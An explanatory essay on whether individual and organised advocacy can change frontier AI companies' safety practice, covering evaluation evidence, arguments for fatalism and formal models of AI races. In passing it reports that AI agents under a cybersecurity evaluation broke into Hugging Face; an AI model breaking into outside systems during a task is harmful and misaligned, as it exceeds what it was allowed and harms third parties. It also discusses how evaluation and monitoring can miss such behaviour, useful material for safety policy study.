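# Can individual advocacy change AI safety practice, and which levers work?

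## The question and what would count as an answer

AI safety practice is the work that AI developers do to prevent harm from their systems. They test models for dangerous abilities, monitor how people use them, guard them against theft, admit outside reviewers, report incidents and sometimes hold a model back. The companies that matter most here are the frontier AI companies, the few that train the most capable general models. The baseline is the usual level of practice among these companies at a given time. Researchers, employees, campaigners, investors and officials have all tried to raise the baseline. Whether they succeed depends on whether practice would have developed in much the same way without them. Fatalism is the view that no realistic effort by individuals or groups will change the outcome, so making the effort is pointless.

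In late 2026, safety practice starts with safety frameworks, which are published policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that state which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Companies test new models before release, and outsiders test some of them. OpenAI dates its support for independent evaluation of early model versions to the launch of GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that takes no payment for the work, lists assessments going back to March 2023 in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Most outside testers have worked through external interfaces shortly before release, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, but this has begun to change. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update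 on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting employee-like access, which makes its members embedded evaluators. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The companies keep some control over what these evaluators publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Governments sometimes step in before a release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it.

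### Three questions and two speeds

Arguments about influence tend to conflate three questions: whether one person can change what an AI company does, whether organised advocacy can, and whether companies and regulators can shift the baseline at all or competition and technology fix it. The answers can differ. If fifty researchers sign a letter and the company gives way, but forty signatures would have been enough, the letter changed the company's decision even though no single signature was necessary. Similarly, a regulator may have the power to put inspectors into every developer's offices even if no campaign can influence the regulator.

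Organised advocacy has the longest research record. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 45 journal articles covering 54 movements or movement organisations. For all but four, researchers had found at least one positive link between a measure of the movement, such as its membership or number of protests, and a political outcome. But the articles lean heavily towards the largest American movements. Only 3 of 24 analyses of labour, black civil rights and feminism found weak influence or none, compared with 13 of 30 for other movements, including one where the movement did itself harm. Nearly all the positive effects also depended on something outside the movement, such as a friendly government. Amenta and colleagues conclude that movements can matter, but that how much they matter compared with parties, institutions and other forces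 remains open. AI safety is a small field by these standards, so the figures for the smaller movements are probably the better guide to it, though none of the figures measures what one member contributed.

Safety practice and AI capability also move at separate speeds. Advocates can try to speed up safety practice, as a campaign for outside inspection does, or slow capability, as a campaign for a pause does. Some proposals do both. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of frontier companies called in September 2026 for pacing the frontier of AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Practice and capability still need to be assessed separately, because danger depends on the gap between them. A company that doubles its testing while its models become four times as capable has improved its practice but may still be running more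 risk.

Safety practice can also get worse. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported that a third-party review had found the leading companies quietly backing away from some of their safety protocols. An advocate who stops a company from dropping a safeguard has therefore had an effect, even though an observer would see no change.

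### From effort to lower risk

Anyone who claims influence has to show that somebody made an effort, that a person with authority decided differently because of it, that staff then did something different, and that harm became less likely as a result. Each step needs separate evidence and can fail in its own way.

A group can benefit from a decision that its advocacy did not cause. Amenta and colleagues describe a study of affirmative action rules at the US Labor Department. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians all benefited from the rules, though the organisations representing them had done little to get them. White ethnic groups pressed for the same benefits and got nothing. An analyst who looked only at who benefited would have wrongly credited those groups' organisations with a successful campaign.

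A decision may change nothing in practice. The organisation scholars Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between policy and practice. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements that followed in November but judges that they fall short of the pledge. Anyone who counted the pledge as a victory in September overestimated the change. In a smaller case, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A revised report would be decent evidence that reviewers can change what a company writes, but it wouldn't show whether they had changed what its engineers do.

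When the decision is a law, this part of the chain is even longer. Researchers on social movements divide lawmaking into setting the agenda, writing the content, passing the bill and implementing it. Protest has its strongest effect on the agenda, for example by prompting a hearing about AI, which is still several stages away from inspections.

Bromley and Powell think a different gap, between means and ends, has become more common and more serious. The organisation does what it promised, but the promised activity does not achieve its purpose. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) offers an example. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated the break-in the following month. Outside evaluators had often tested only the final version of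 a model, just before release. The behaviour behind the break-in arose much earlier in development, so a company could have run all of those tests faithfully and still missed it.

People who study regulation faced this problem long ago. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) describes an OECD scheme that measures inputs (such as a programme's budget), outputs and outcomes as separate steps. Borck, Coglianese and Nash (2011), writing about voluntary environmental programmes, treat the link from a programme's social effects to the state of the environment as a separate research task. Coglianese's *Evaluating Regulatory Performance* advises evaluators to measure the ultimate problem wherever they can.

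Researchers mostly can't count the AI harms that worry people most, because those are catastrophes that have not happened. They have to use changes in safety practice as a proxy for changes in risk. Economists do something similar. Opportunity Insights, a research group, showed that employment figures from the first year and a half of a Californian job-training experiment could have been used to estimate its effect over nine years. The method works only under certain assumptions, chiefly that the programme affects long-term outcomes entirely through the short-term outcomes measured. The economists had the later figures and could check their estimate. No such record connects safety practices with averted AI catastrophes, so the claim that these practices reduce the risk of catastrophe rests more on engineering argument than on data.

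### Counterfactual effect

The counterfactual effect of an effort is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation*, which draws on a project covering 24 regulations, calls a credible counterfactual the most demanding part of judging a rule after the fact, even though the researchers could measure pollution.

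The size of advocates' effect depends heavily on whether they created a practice or brought it forward. Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps to found new charities, calls the second a "counterfactual speed-up". It imagines campaigners in 1975 asking American companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Even if the campaign had taken ten years to succeed, it would have advanced the change by about thirty years, because other groups took up the demand so late. The campaign's effect would be those thirty years of better conditions, since hens would have had the same conditions after that anyway.

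Some invented numbers make the arithmetic plain. Suppose a safety practice cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points for every month it is in force. With a campaign it arrives in month 18; without one it would have arrived in month 24. Then

effect = monthly reduction × months gained = 0.1 × (24 − 18) = 0.6 percentage points.

If the practice stays in force until month 60, its total value over that time is 0.1 × 42, or 4.2 points. Campaigners who claim all 4.2 points overstate their effect sevenfold. The claim would be correct only if, without them, the practice would not have appeared before month 60.

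Usually no one knows which of these cases is true. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the practice would have come in month 24 regardless, and a 20 per cent chance that it would not have come at all in the period. The expected effect is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 4.2, about 1.3 points, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the less likely case. Estimates of influence therefore depend heavily on replaceability, the claim that if one person or company does not do something, another soon will.

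The example also assumes that every month is equally dangerous. If a much more capable model came out in month 19 and the practice was worth 0.3 points a month through month 24, the same six months would be worth 1.8 points. Adopting a practice sooner can be worth much more when capability is advancing quickly during the months gained.

### The levers

A lever is a way for someone inside or outside a company to change its safety practice. Legislators can write safety duties into law and give inspectors the power to check compliance. Courts can hold a company liable for harm its systems cause, and insurers can charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them. Government departments can put safety conditions into procurement contracts, and ordinary customers can switch to another company. Investors can attach conditions to their money. Staff can object, refuse a task, resign or report wrongdoing.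 Journalists and campaigners can use publicity, industry bodies can agree on voluntary standards, and researchers can reduce the cost of safeguards so that companies adopt them without much pressure.

The levers act at different points in the chain. Publicity mainly affects what a company decides, whereas inspection affects whether it carries out its decisions. The levers also overlap. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI used publicity by ranking companies' models on how well their safeguards resist attack, and also proposed a minimum standard based on defences that some developers already run. When a company improves its safeguards after a poor ranking, a lawsuit and a new statute in the same year, it is hard to separate their effects.

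### What each kind of evidence can show

Coglianese's essay in The Regulatory Review ranks randomised experiments as the best way to find out whether a rule worked, followed by statistical studies of observational data and then carefully matched cases. The ranking is sound, but no one can randomly assign half the frontier AI companies to a new law. For AI, the best methods are available mainly for the early links in the chain from advocacy to its effects.

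Randomised experiments can show whether an argument persuades people. Researchers choose at random who reads it, so readers and non-readers are otherwise alike on average, and a large enough gap in their later opinions can be attributed to the argument. But measuring opinions doesn't show what a persuaded official will do about a bill.

A natural experiment uses a change that the researcher did not choose, such as a law that only some states pass. *When effects cannot be estimated* (2021), a paper on state laws that widen access to the overdose antidote naloxone, sets out what such a study must assume. One state's law must not affect outcomes in other states. Also, among states that are alike in the relevant ways, some must have had a real chance of passing the law and some of going without it. Both conditions are hard to meet for AI. A developer that sells one model nationwide may well change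 it everywhere to comply with a California law, and then Texas is no longer a valid comparison. The few frontier companies also include few close matches. Good natural experiments on inspection or liability therefore come from other industries, and the reader has to judge how well they apply to AI.

Comparing AI companies with one another is easier. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but FAR.AI broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. All four companies are American and compete in the same market, so technology and competition alone probably don't determine practice. The test doesn't explain the difference, which could come from the founders, the staff, the customers or earlier criticism.

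Mathematical models show what follows from assumptions, such as how much a company gains by being first. They can show that a lever could work, or under what conditions a race would cancel its effect, but we need data to tell whether real companies meet those conditions. Surveys record what people believe or say they would do. They can show whether voters want regulation, and employees' answers can reveal practices that outsiders never see, but an expert's opinion that a campaign succeeded doesn't establish that it did.

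That leaves single cases, the source of most claims about AI advocacy. In a forum thread started by joshcmorrison, one contributor reasons that if an article is very widely read and its proposals then become policy, the article was probably part of the cause. That may be right, but an article can also find many readers because officials are already moving toward its proposals. Process tracing tests rival explanations by looking for the evidence each would have left. If a campaign changed a company's mind, the company's internal plans should shift after the campaign began. If the company had meant to act all along, there should be budgets and drafts from before the campaign. Witnesses with no stake in the answer also help. Founders Pledge, a charity adviser mentioned in the same thread, consults independent referees when it evaluates policy organisations.

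Even well-traced cases mislead if they are all successes. Bridgespan's *Betting on the Tortoise* (2024) examined ten major national policy victories in the United States and found that each took, on average, at least 40 smaller wins over about 25 years. Large victories may come about this way, but finding out would require also counting the small wins of campaigns that lost.

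## Arguments that one person's effort cannot matter

Some people think general arguments show that one person's effort is wasted, so evidence about particular campaigns is unnecessary. Four such arguments are common in discussions of AI. The argument from inevitability applies to everyone, including governments. The argument from replaceability applies to a particular researcher or company, and the argument from smallness applies to one person among many. The fourth argument accepts that safety practice improves but attributes the improvement to customers.

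### Inevitability

On September 8, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea of slowing AI development. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The argument is that a powerful technology gives its owners an economic or military advantage, which rivals will not give up. On this view, anyone who does give it up loses ground until they copy their rivals or become irrelevant, so the technology arrives whatever any one country, company or person wants.

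The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave this reasoning a careful form in 2015. He treated "technological determinism", which scholars had come to use mainly as a term of criticism, as a family of claims that differ in degree. Some concern how far technology develops beyond anyone's control (its autonomy), and others concern how strongly it shapes society once it exists. A person can accept one kind without the other. For example, they might believe that cars were bound to reshape cities once they spread, but that their spread depended on political decisions about roads.

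Dafoe also proposed a mechanism, which he called military-economic adaptationism. People remain free to choose their technologies, but under economic and military competition, societies that choose badly lose wars, grow poorer or imitate their neighbours, so in the long run the survivors resemble one another. Milner and Solstad provide some evidence for this in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion, and that competition among states makes leaders readier to speed up adoption. But their work also implies that the pressure varies with the state of world politics, and it concerns the adoption of technology that mostly came from abroad rather than decisions about what to build at the frontier.

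Dafoe himself gives the best reply, which is that determinists and their opponents can both be right, at different scales. Nearly every country now has an electricity grid, and it is hard to imagine a rich country without one. But sockets and voltages differ between countries because early engineers and officials made different choices. The arrival of very capable AI may be like the arrival of grids, but whether companies let outsiders test a model early in its development is much more like the choice of socket. *No True Scotland*, an essay on surprising differences between the technologies of premodern societies, argues that there are more workable paths than people assume, though it also considers whether these cases tell us much about modern technology.

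Timing matters as well as scale. *On Inevitability* (2026) points out that "inevitable" covers the whole future, in which almost anything may happen, and suggests attaching a number of years to the word. Something isn't worth building today just because it will come eventually. A person could be certain that superhuman AI will exist by 2100 and still think much depends on whether it comes in 2028 or 2040, and on what safeguards exist by then.

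Bessent's premise about China also needs qualifying. Eight days after his remark, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States was open to discussing shared AI risks with China. Later that month, President Trump and President Xi agreed on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. By November, Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Although the dialogue included no commitment to slow development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes, the two rivals were still willing to work together on safety practice.

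The argument from inevitability is about AI capability. It applies to safety practice only if careful developers lose so much speed that competition eliminates them. That is plausible if they hold a model back for a year, but not if they only report incidents. Researchers have used formal models of races to study how large the slowdown must be before it matters. Governments have also held back a few technologies despite competitive pressure, which would be impossible if the strict version of the argument were true.

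### Determinism, fatalism and belief

A fixed future doesn't imply that effort is pointless. Cicero reports a puzzle called the Idle Argument: if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, replied that you may be fated to recover *by* calling the doctor.

Determinism is the view that everything follows from earlier causes, and people's efforts are among those causes. If companies were always going to admit outside evaluators because campaigners were always going to press for it, the outcome was determined, but the campaigners still brought it about. A fatalist also has to show that the companies would have admitted evaluators without the campaign. This counterfactual claim needs the same sort of evidence as the advocate's claim to have succeeded.

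Believing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable may help bring it about. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines the confident prediction that AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, will soon transform society. It traces one strand of the prediction to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first because the gains were so large. The paper concludes that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. An executive who thinks that AGI is coming regardless, and that second place is worthless, spends more on building it. That spending brings AGI closer and alarms rival executives. *On Inevitability* attributes much the same reasoning to AI companies and national-security officials.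 Bessent's remark fits the pattern, since his reason for not pausing was what he believed China would do.

Fisher and Severini argue for this loop but do not test it. If belief drives the loop, companies must be spending more than they would for ordinary profit. That seems more likely for the early years, when AI laboratories earned little, than for 2026, when the business is very lucrative. A proper test would compare early investment by firms whose leaders expected AGI with investment by similar firms whose leaders did not. An individual also cannot easily escape the loop, because an executive who stops believing in the race still faces rivals who believe in it.

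Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, adds that AI companies benefit when other people think AI is inevitable, because they make money from its adoption. That is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make it false. His example of a reversal is the smartphone, which seemed a fixed part of teenage life until American school districts began to ban it. The bans changed how children use phones at school but didn't end the phone industry, which again suggests that it is easier to change how people use a technology than to eliminate it.

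Fatalism about safety practice can also reinforce itself. If people who might have pressed a company to change decide that doing so is useless, the company faces less pressure and changes less, which gives others more reason to be fatalistic.

### Replaceability

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic rather than contribute to what he saw as a reckless race with OpenAI. A sceptic would answer that Anthropic can hire someone else. The sceptic assumes that another person is able and willing to do the work, will start soon, and will produce nearly the same result.

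The history of science lends this argument some support. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They took this as a sign that once the necessary knowledge exists, somebody will take the next step. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton, who had studied 264 such "multiples", argued that they are the normal case, partly because many scientists drop a line of work when they learn that a rival has finished first.

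Yet Merton did not think that scientists were interchangeable. The physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiples, and it took about thirty other scientists to duplicate those discoveries, so on this view it would take many people to replace him. Lists of multiples are also biased because they include only cases in which a substitute turned up. If only one person was ever close to an idea and never pursued it, the idea would not appear on any list.

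Deaths provide better evidence, because they remove people at moments that have little to do with how their work is going. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, and compared economic growth in the five years before and after each death. Growth changed more around these deaths than chance would explain. By their estimate, replacing an average leader with one who is a standard deviation better (better than about five leaders in six) adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Growth didn't rise or fall on average, and the change after each death depended on who came next.

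The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate was 2.1 points. Jones and Olken detected none in democracies, though with only 22 deaths of democratic leaders they could easily have missed one. Among autocracies, they found strong effects in countries without political parties and no effect in countries with them. Individuals seem to matter most where little constrains them. Extending this from national growth to companies is speculative, but if it holds, a chief executive who controls the board matters more than one who answers to it. The result also applies only to leaders in general and, as *Leader Value Added* points out, reveals little about any particular leader's contribution.

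If each leader closely resembled the last, the deaths would not show up in the study's figures, however powerful the office. This bears directly on replaceability, because a person in an important job makes a difference only to the extent that the likely successor would have acted differently.

Scientists are a closer comparison for AI researchers. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. Output fell most among those who worked on the topics most similar to the star's, while co-authors of stars with good connections to funders saw no larger a drop than others. The study concludes that output fell because the co-authors had lost the star's ideas.

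*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared subfields after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists with the subfields of similar scientists who lived. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in those subfields, while people who had never worked with them published more (8.6 per cent more on average, according to the working-paper version). These newcomers drew on different literature, and their work was unusually likely to be highly cited. Others therefore filled the gap, but with different work. Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and seldom because that figure controlled grants or journals. A prominent person can therefore change a field's direction, sometimes for the worse, in ways that colleagues don't notice until afterwards.

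Azoulay and colleagues warn against extending their findings to fields such as particle physics, where expensive equipment concentrates research in a few large teams. Frontier AI looks more like particle physics than like biomedicine. *On Inevitability* argues that only a handful of firms can afford to advance the frontier, and that so few people are able to do the work that they keep moving between the same companies. This scarcity makes each researcher harder to replace, but it also means that one who resigns from a frontier company may soon be working for another, which cancels part of the resignation's effect.

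The replaceability argument is most convincing where there are many close substitutes, such as applicants for a junior engineering job, or companies with similar models a few months apart. It is weaker where someone sets a standard early, because others then copy it, including its details. Sam Altman's promise of embedded evaluators in September explicitly matched one that Anthropic had made. If another company had first made a weaker promise, OpenAI might have matched that instead.

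The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is also stronger for building AI than for making it safe. If a company declines to train a profitable model, a rival will train a similar one, but no rival will do the company's safety testing for it. Advocates, too, are easily replaced only if someone else wants the same change and can pay for the work. In Charity Entrepreneurship's example of caged hens, decades passed before other groups took up the demand.

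People who take replaceability seriously can also discount a person's effect too much. Suppose a researcher who would otherwise have left the field brings a safeguard forward by six months, and the next-best applicant would have managed four. The researcher's effect in that job is two months. But if that applicant instead takes a safety post that would have stayed empty and gains three months there, the researcher's total effect is five months.

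### Smallness

Someone who accepts that a movement can succeed may still doubt that joining it achieves anything. If 5,000 people write to a company, it will do the same thing as if 4,999 had written. Each writer can reason this way, so each letter seems useless, even though the letters together have an effect.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit counted the belief that one person's effort cannot matter among several mistakes in moral arithmetic. People ignore tiny chances and tiny effects even when very many others stand to benefit. A single vote almost never decides a national election, but if it does, it affects everyone in the country, and the size of the effect can make up for the small chance. Shelly Kagan applied the idea to shopping in 2011. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers who give up a chicken change nothing, but one in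 25 causes the butcher to order one batch fewer, which spares 25 chickens. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands should therefore expect to spare one chicken, as if the butcher ordered them singly.

Some invented numbers carry this over to safety practice. Say 5,000 people write to an AI company to demand more safety testing, and the company hires 50 testers in response. The average effect is 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01 testers per letter. If the company hires one tester for every hundred letters, each writer has a 1 in 100 chance of completing a hundred:

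expected effect = 1/100 × 1 tester = 0.01 testers.

This equals the average, as Kagan's argument predicts.

The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that real organisations seldom respond so evenly. Shops throw away unsold meat and suppliers hold spare stock, so a small change in demand usually doesn't reach a farm. The chance of triggering a change can therefore be far smaller than the batch size suggests.

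Keep the 5,000 letters and the 50 testers, but suppose that the company hires all 50 if it receives at least 4,000 letters and otherwise hires nobody. The average is still 0.01. Now a letter makes a difference only if exactly 3,999 other people write. If the writer is fairly sure that about 5,000 will, give or take a few hundred, the chance of that is roughly one in a million:

expected effect = 1/1,000,000 × 50 testers = 0.00005 testers.

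That is one two-hundredth of the average. The thousand surplus letters act as the buffer.

Budolfson's objection is sound, but it depends on what the letter writer knows. A writer who thinks any number of other letters from 0 to 9,999 is equally likely has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive, so the expected effect is 0.005 testers, half the average. If the writer instead expects a close result, with any number from 3,500 to 4,499 equally likely, the chance is 1 in 1,000 and the expected effect is 0.05 testers, five times the average. One more person's effort has a much larger expected effect when a campaign is near its threshold than when it will clearly win or lose.

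This favours small groups. Someone on a board of seven directors is often close to casting the deciding vote, which is almost never true of someone signing a petition with a million names. Real efforts also influence one another, unlike the letters in the example. A respected engineer who signs early may bring in thirty colleagues, and the calculation should then include all of them.

### Improvement that would have come anyway

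The last argument is that commercial pressure would have improved safety practice at about the same pace if no one had campaigned for it. Customers dislike AI systems that make things up, leak data or delete files, and companies work on safety because they lose money when customers leave. According to this argument, the same work also reduces the larger dangers.

Much of this is true. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the training favours the answers they prefer. Researchers worried about safety did much to develop this method, but it also made chatbots pleasant to use, so companies would have had good reason to invent something like it themselves. In such cases, advocates can claim at most that they made the method arrive some months sooner.

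The argument is weakest in assuming that pleasing customers also reduces the larger dangers. A business that rents a coding agent wants its own code to work. It has much less interest in whether the same developer's agents break into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Economists call such harms to third parties externalities, and markets provide too little protection against them. Customer demand explains reliability much better than it explains why a company would refuse to help with biological weapons, delay a profitable model, or let outsiders publish criticism of it.

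Both explanations predict that practice will improve, so improvement alone cannot decide between them. Looking at practices that customers never see, such as tests of models that a company uses only internally, can help. If these improve as fast as the reliability that customers do see, something besides customers is probably driving the improvement. Advocates are also more likely to have had influence if a company adopts a measure they drafted, including the expensive parts, soon after they demanded it.

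It would also help to compare companies with the same customers but different critics. FAR.AI's test of four leading models showed that practice varies within one market, but not why. The review that found companies quietly retreating from safety protocols fits poorly with the idea that growing demand steadily raises standards. Accidents may also change practice. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development, and the pause may have come from alarmed engineers rather than from customers or campaigners.

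Companies' responses to proposed laws are harder to interpret. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require. Both can be true, because a company may want a practice without wanting a legal duty to maintain it. But if the company drops the practice in a bad year, its own interest was not enough to sustain it.

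### What is left of fatalism

Some critics of the AI safety movement think its early warnings drew founders and money into AI and so helped start the race. If they are right, a few people had a large effect, though a harmful one, so fatalism is wrong. None of the four arguments shows that individual effort makes no difference.

A careful fatalist can concede that advocates change practice and still argue that even successful advocacy barely changes the chance of catastrophe. On this view, competition limits how cautious a frontier company can be. Advocates mostly win measures that demand little of the company, such as a published policy, an extra round of tests or a visit from evaluators. The measures that would reduce the danger most, such as holding back a model for many months, would put the company too far behind its competitors. Most people who try to help are also nowhere near tipping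 a decision, and others could do much of what they do.

The argument that competition leaves too little room for one person's advocacy to matter is coherent, and it may be true of many people and campaigns. But it is an empirical claim that depends on how much a company can concede without falling behind its rivals. A single company that gave up a large commercial advantage under pressure and stayed at the frontier would be strong evidence against it. So would a law or agreement that imposed the same costs on every competitor, since the constraint comes from rivals who don't bear those costs.

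## Models and laboratory games of companies racing

How cautious a company can be in a race depends on how far ahead it is, what it loses by coming second, and how its rivals respond. Formal models of races assign a number to each of these factors, so researchers can work out when a company's caution reduces the danger and when it only lets a less careful rival win.

### One team's caution and a common floor

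Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the model from which much later work starts. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, which measures how fast it could go if it took no precautions, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Then

score = capability − safety level.

The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the risk of disaster is 30 per cent. The losers' safety levels don't directly affect this risk, because their AI doesn't arrive first.

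A team's choice also depends on how much it minds losing. The model's measure of this, enmity, runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself. At 1, or full enmity, it considers a rival's victory as bad as disaster. At 0.4, a rival's victory is 40 per cent as bad as disaster, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains in its restatement of the model.

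Suppose two teams with full enmity have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.6, and each knows the other's. The weaker team chooses no safety and scores 0.6. The leader can stay in front with any safety level below 0.4, so it chooses one just under that, and the risk is about 60 per cent.

Now suppose an advocate persuades only the leader to adopt a safety level of 0.5. This makes things worse however the weaker team responds, because the leader's score drops to 0.5 and the weaker team can win. If the weaker team stays at zero safety, it wins and disaster is certain. It would do slightly better by raising its safety to just under 0.1, which would still let it win and leave a risk of about 90 per cent.

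If both teams must meet a safety floor of 0.5, the weaker team can score no more than 0.1. The leader has a lead of 0.4, so it can raise its safety level to almost 0.9 and still outscore the weaker team. The risk then falls to about 10 per cent.

| Case | Leader's safety | Weaker team's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.4 | 0 | Leader | 60% |
| Leader alone adopts 0.5, rival stays at zero | 0.5 | 0 | Weaker team | 100% |
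| Leader alone adopts 0.5, rival adjusts | 0.5 | 0.1 | Weaker team | 90% |
| Both must meet a floor of 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Leader | 10% |

By the same arithmetic, a leader's caution backfires only when it sets the leader back by more than its lead. If the leader had carelessly settled at 0.2, an advocate who moved it to just under 0.4 would cut the risk from 80 to about 60 per cent, and the leader would still win the race. The usual lesson, that unilateral caution backfires while common rules work, is therefore too simple.

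Persuading the weaker team can help too. If it bound itself to a safety level of 0.3, the leader could raise its own to 0.7 and still win, and the risk would fall to 30 per cent. The weaker team would give up nothing, since it was going to lose anyway. But once the leader had done so, the weaker team could win by breaking its promise, so somebody would have to enforce it.

Lower enmity also makes the race safer. In equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no team gains by changing its own choice alone,

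leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity of 0.5, the leader in the example can keep its safety level at 0.8. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.4, which would leave it no better off than losing to a team twice as safe. Bova and colleagues study one way to reduce enmity, a windfall clause, under which developers promise to give away a large share of any extreme profits. If both teams in the example pledge half to causes that each values at 60 per cent of winning the prize itself, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.64. In Bova and colleagues' design, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so it is also a common rule.

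Adding competitors raises the risk because it shrinks the leader's likely margin over the next team. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

The leader's caution can be so harmful in this model because of two strong assumptions: even the smallest lead wins the whole race, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Neither assumption fits the frontier companies of 2026 well. They sell similar AI models released months apart, and a company that falls slightly behind keeps many of its customers. The model also assumes that every unit of safety slows a company by the same amount. That may be roughly right for holding back an AI model, but it greatly overstates how much reporting incidents slows a company.

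### Racing and pacing

In the 2013 model, each team chooses once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when at least one firm's capability is above the threshold, and it can become more likely as the more capable firm moves further above it. Each firm cares only about its profits, which rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

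The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain restraint. When it is high, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can sustain pacing, which means advancing no faster than the threshold. In between, either can happen, because each firm does whatever it expects the other to do.

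The boundaries of this middle zone are simple. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them. Then

lower boundary = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper boundary = (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.0. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 0.9. If the firms start level, each firm's future profits are worth about 16 per cent more when both pace than when both race. Yet a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing is about 1.5 per cent worse off, which is enough to keep both racing.

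In the middle zone, an advocate who changes what the firms expect of each other could move both from racing to pacing, even without a legal penalty for racing. This is a more exact version of the loop that Fisher and Severini describe, in which executives race because they believe others will.

Safety researchers can also help, because faster safety progress lowers both boundaries. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5. With the hazard constant at 0.4, two firms that could previously only race can then sustain pacing.

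Secrecy makes pacing harder because companies have internal models that the public hasn't seen, so a firm can speed up for some time before its rival notices. With a six-month lag and g = 0.5, a firm that breaks away gains the equivalent of three months' full-speed development before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead. In the middle zone, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by tracking internal progress. But this works only if rivals learn what the evaluators find, and a company with the right to redact reports could keep a breakaway hidden.

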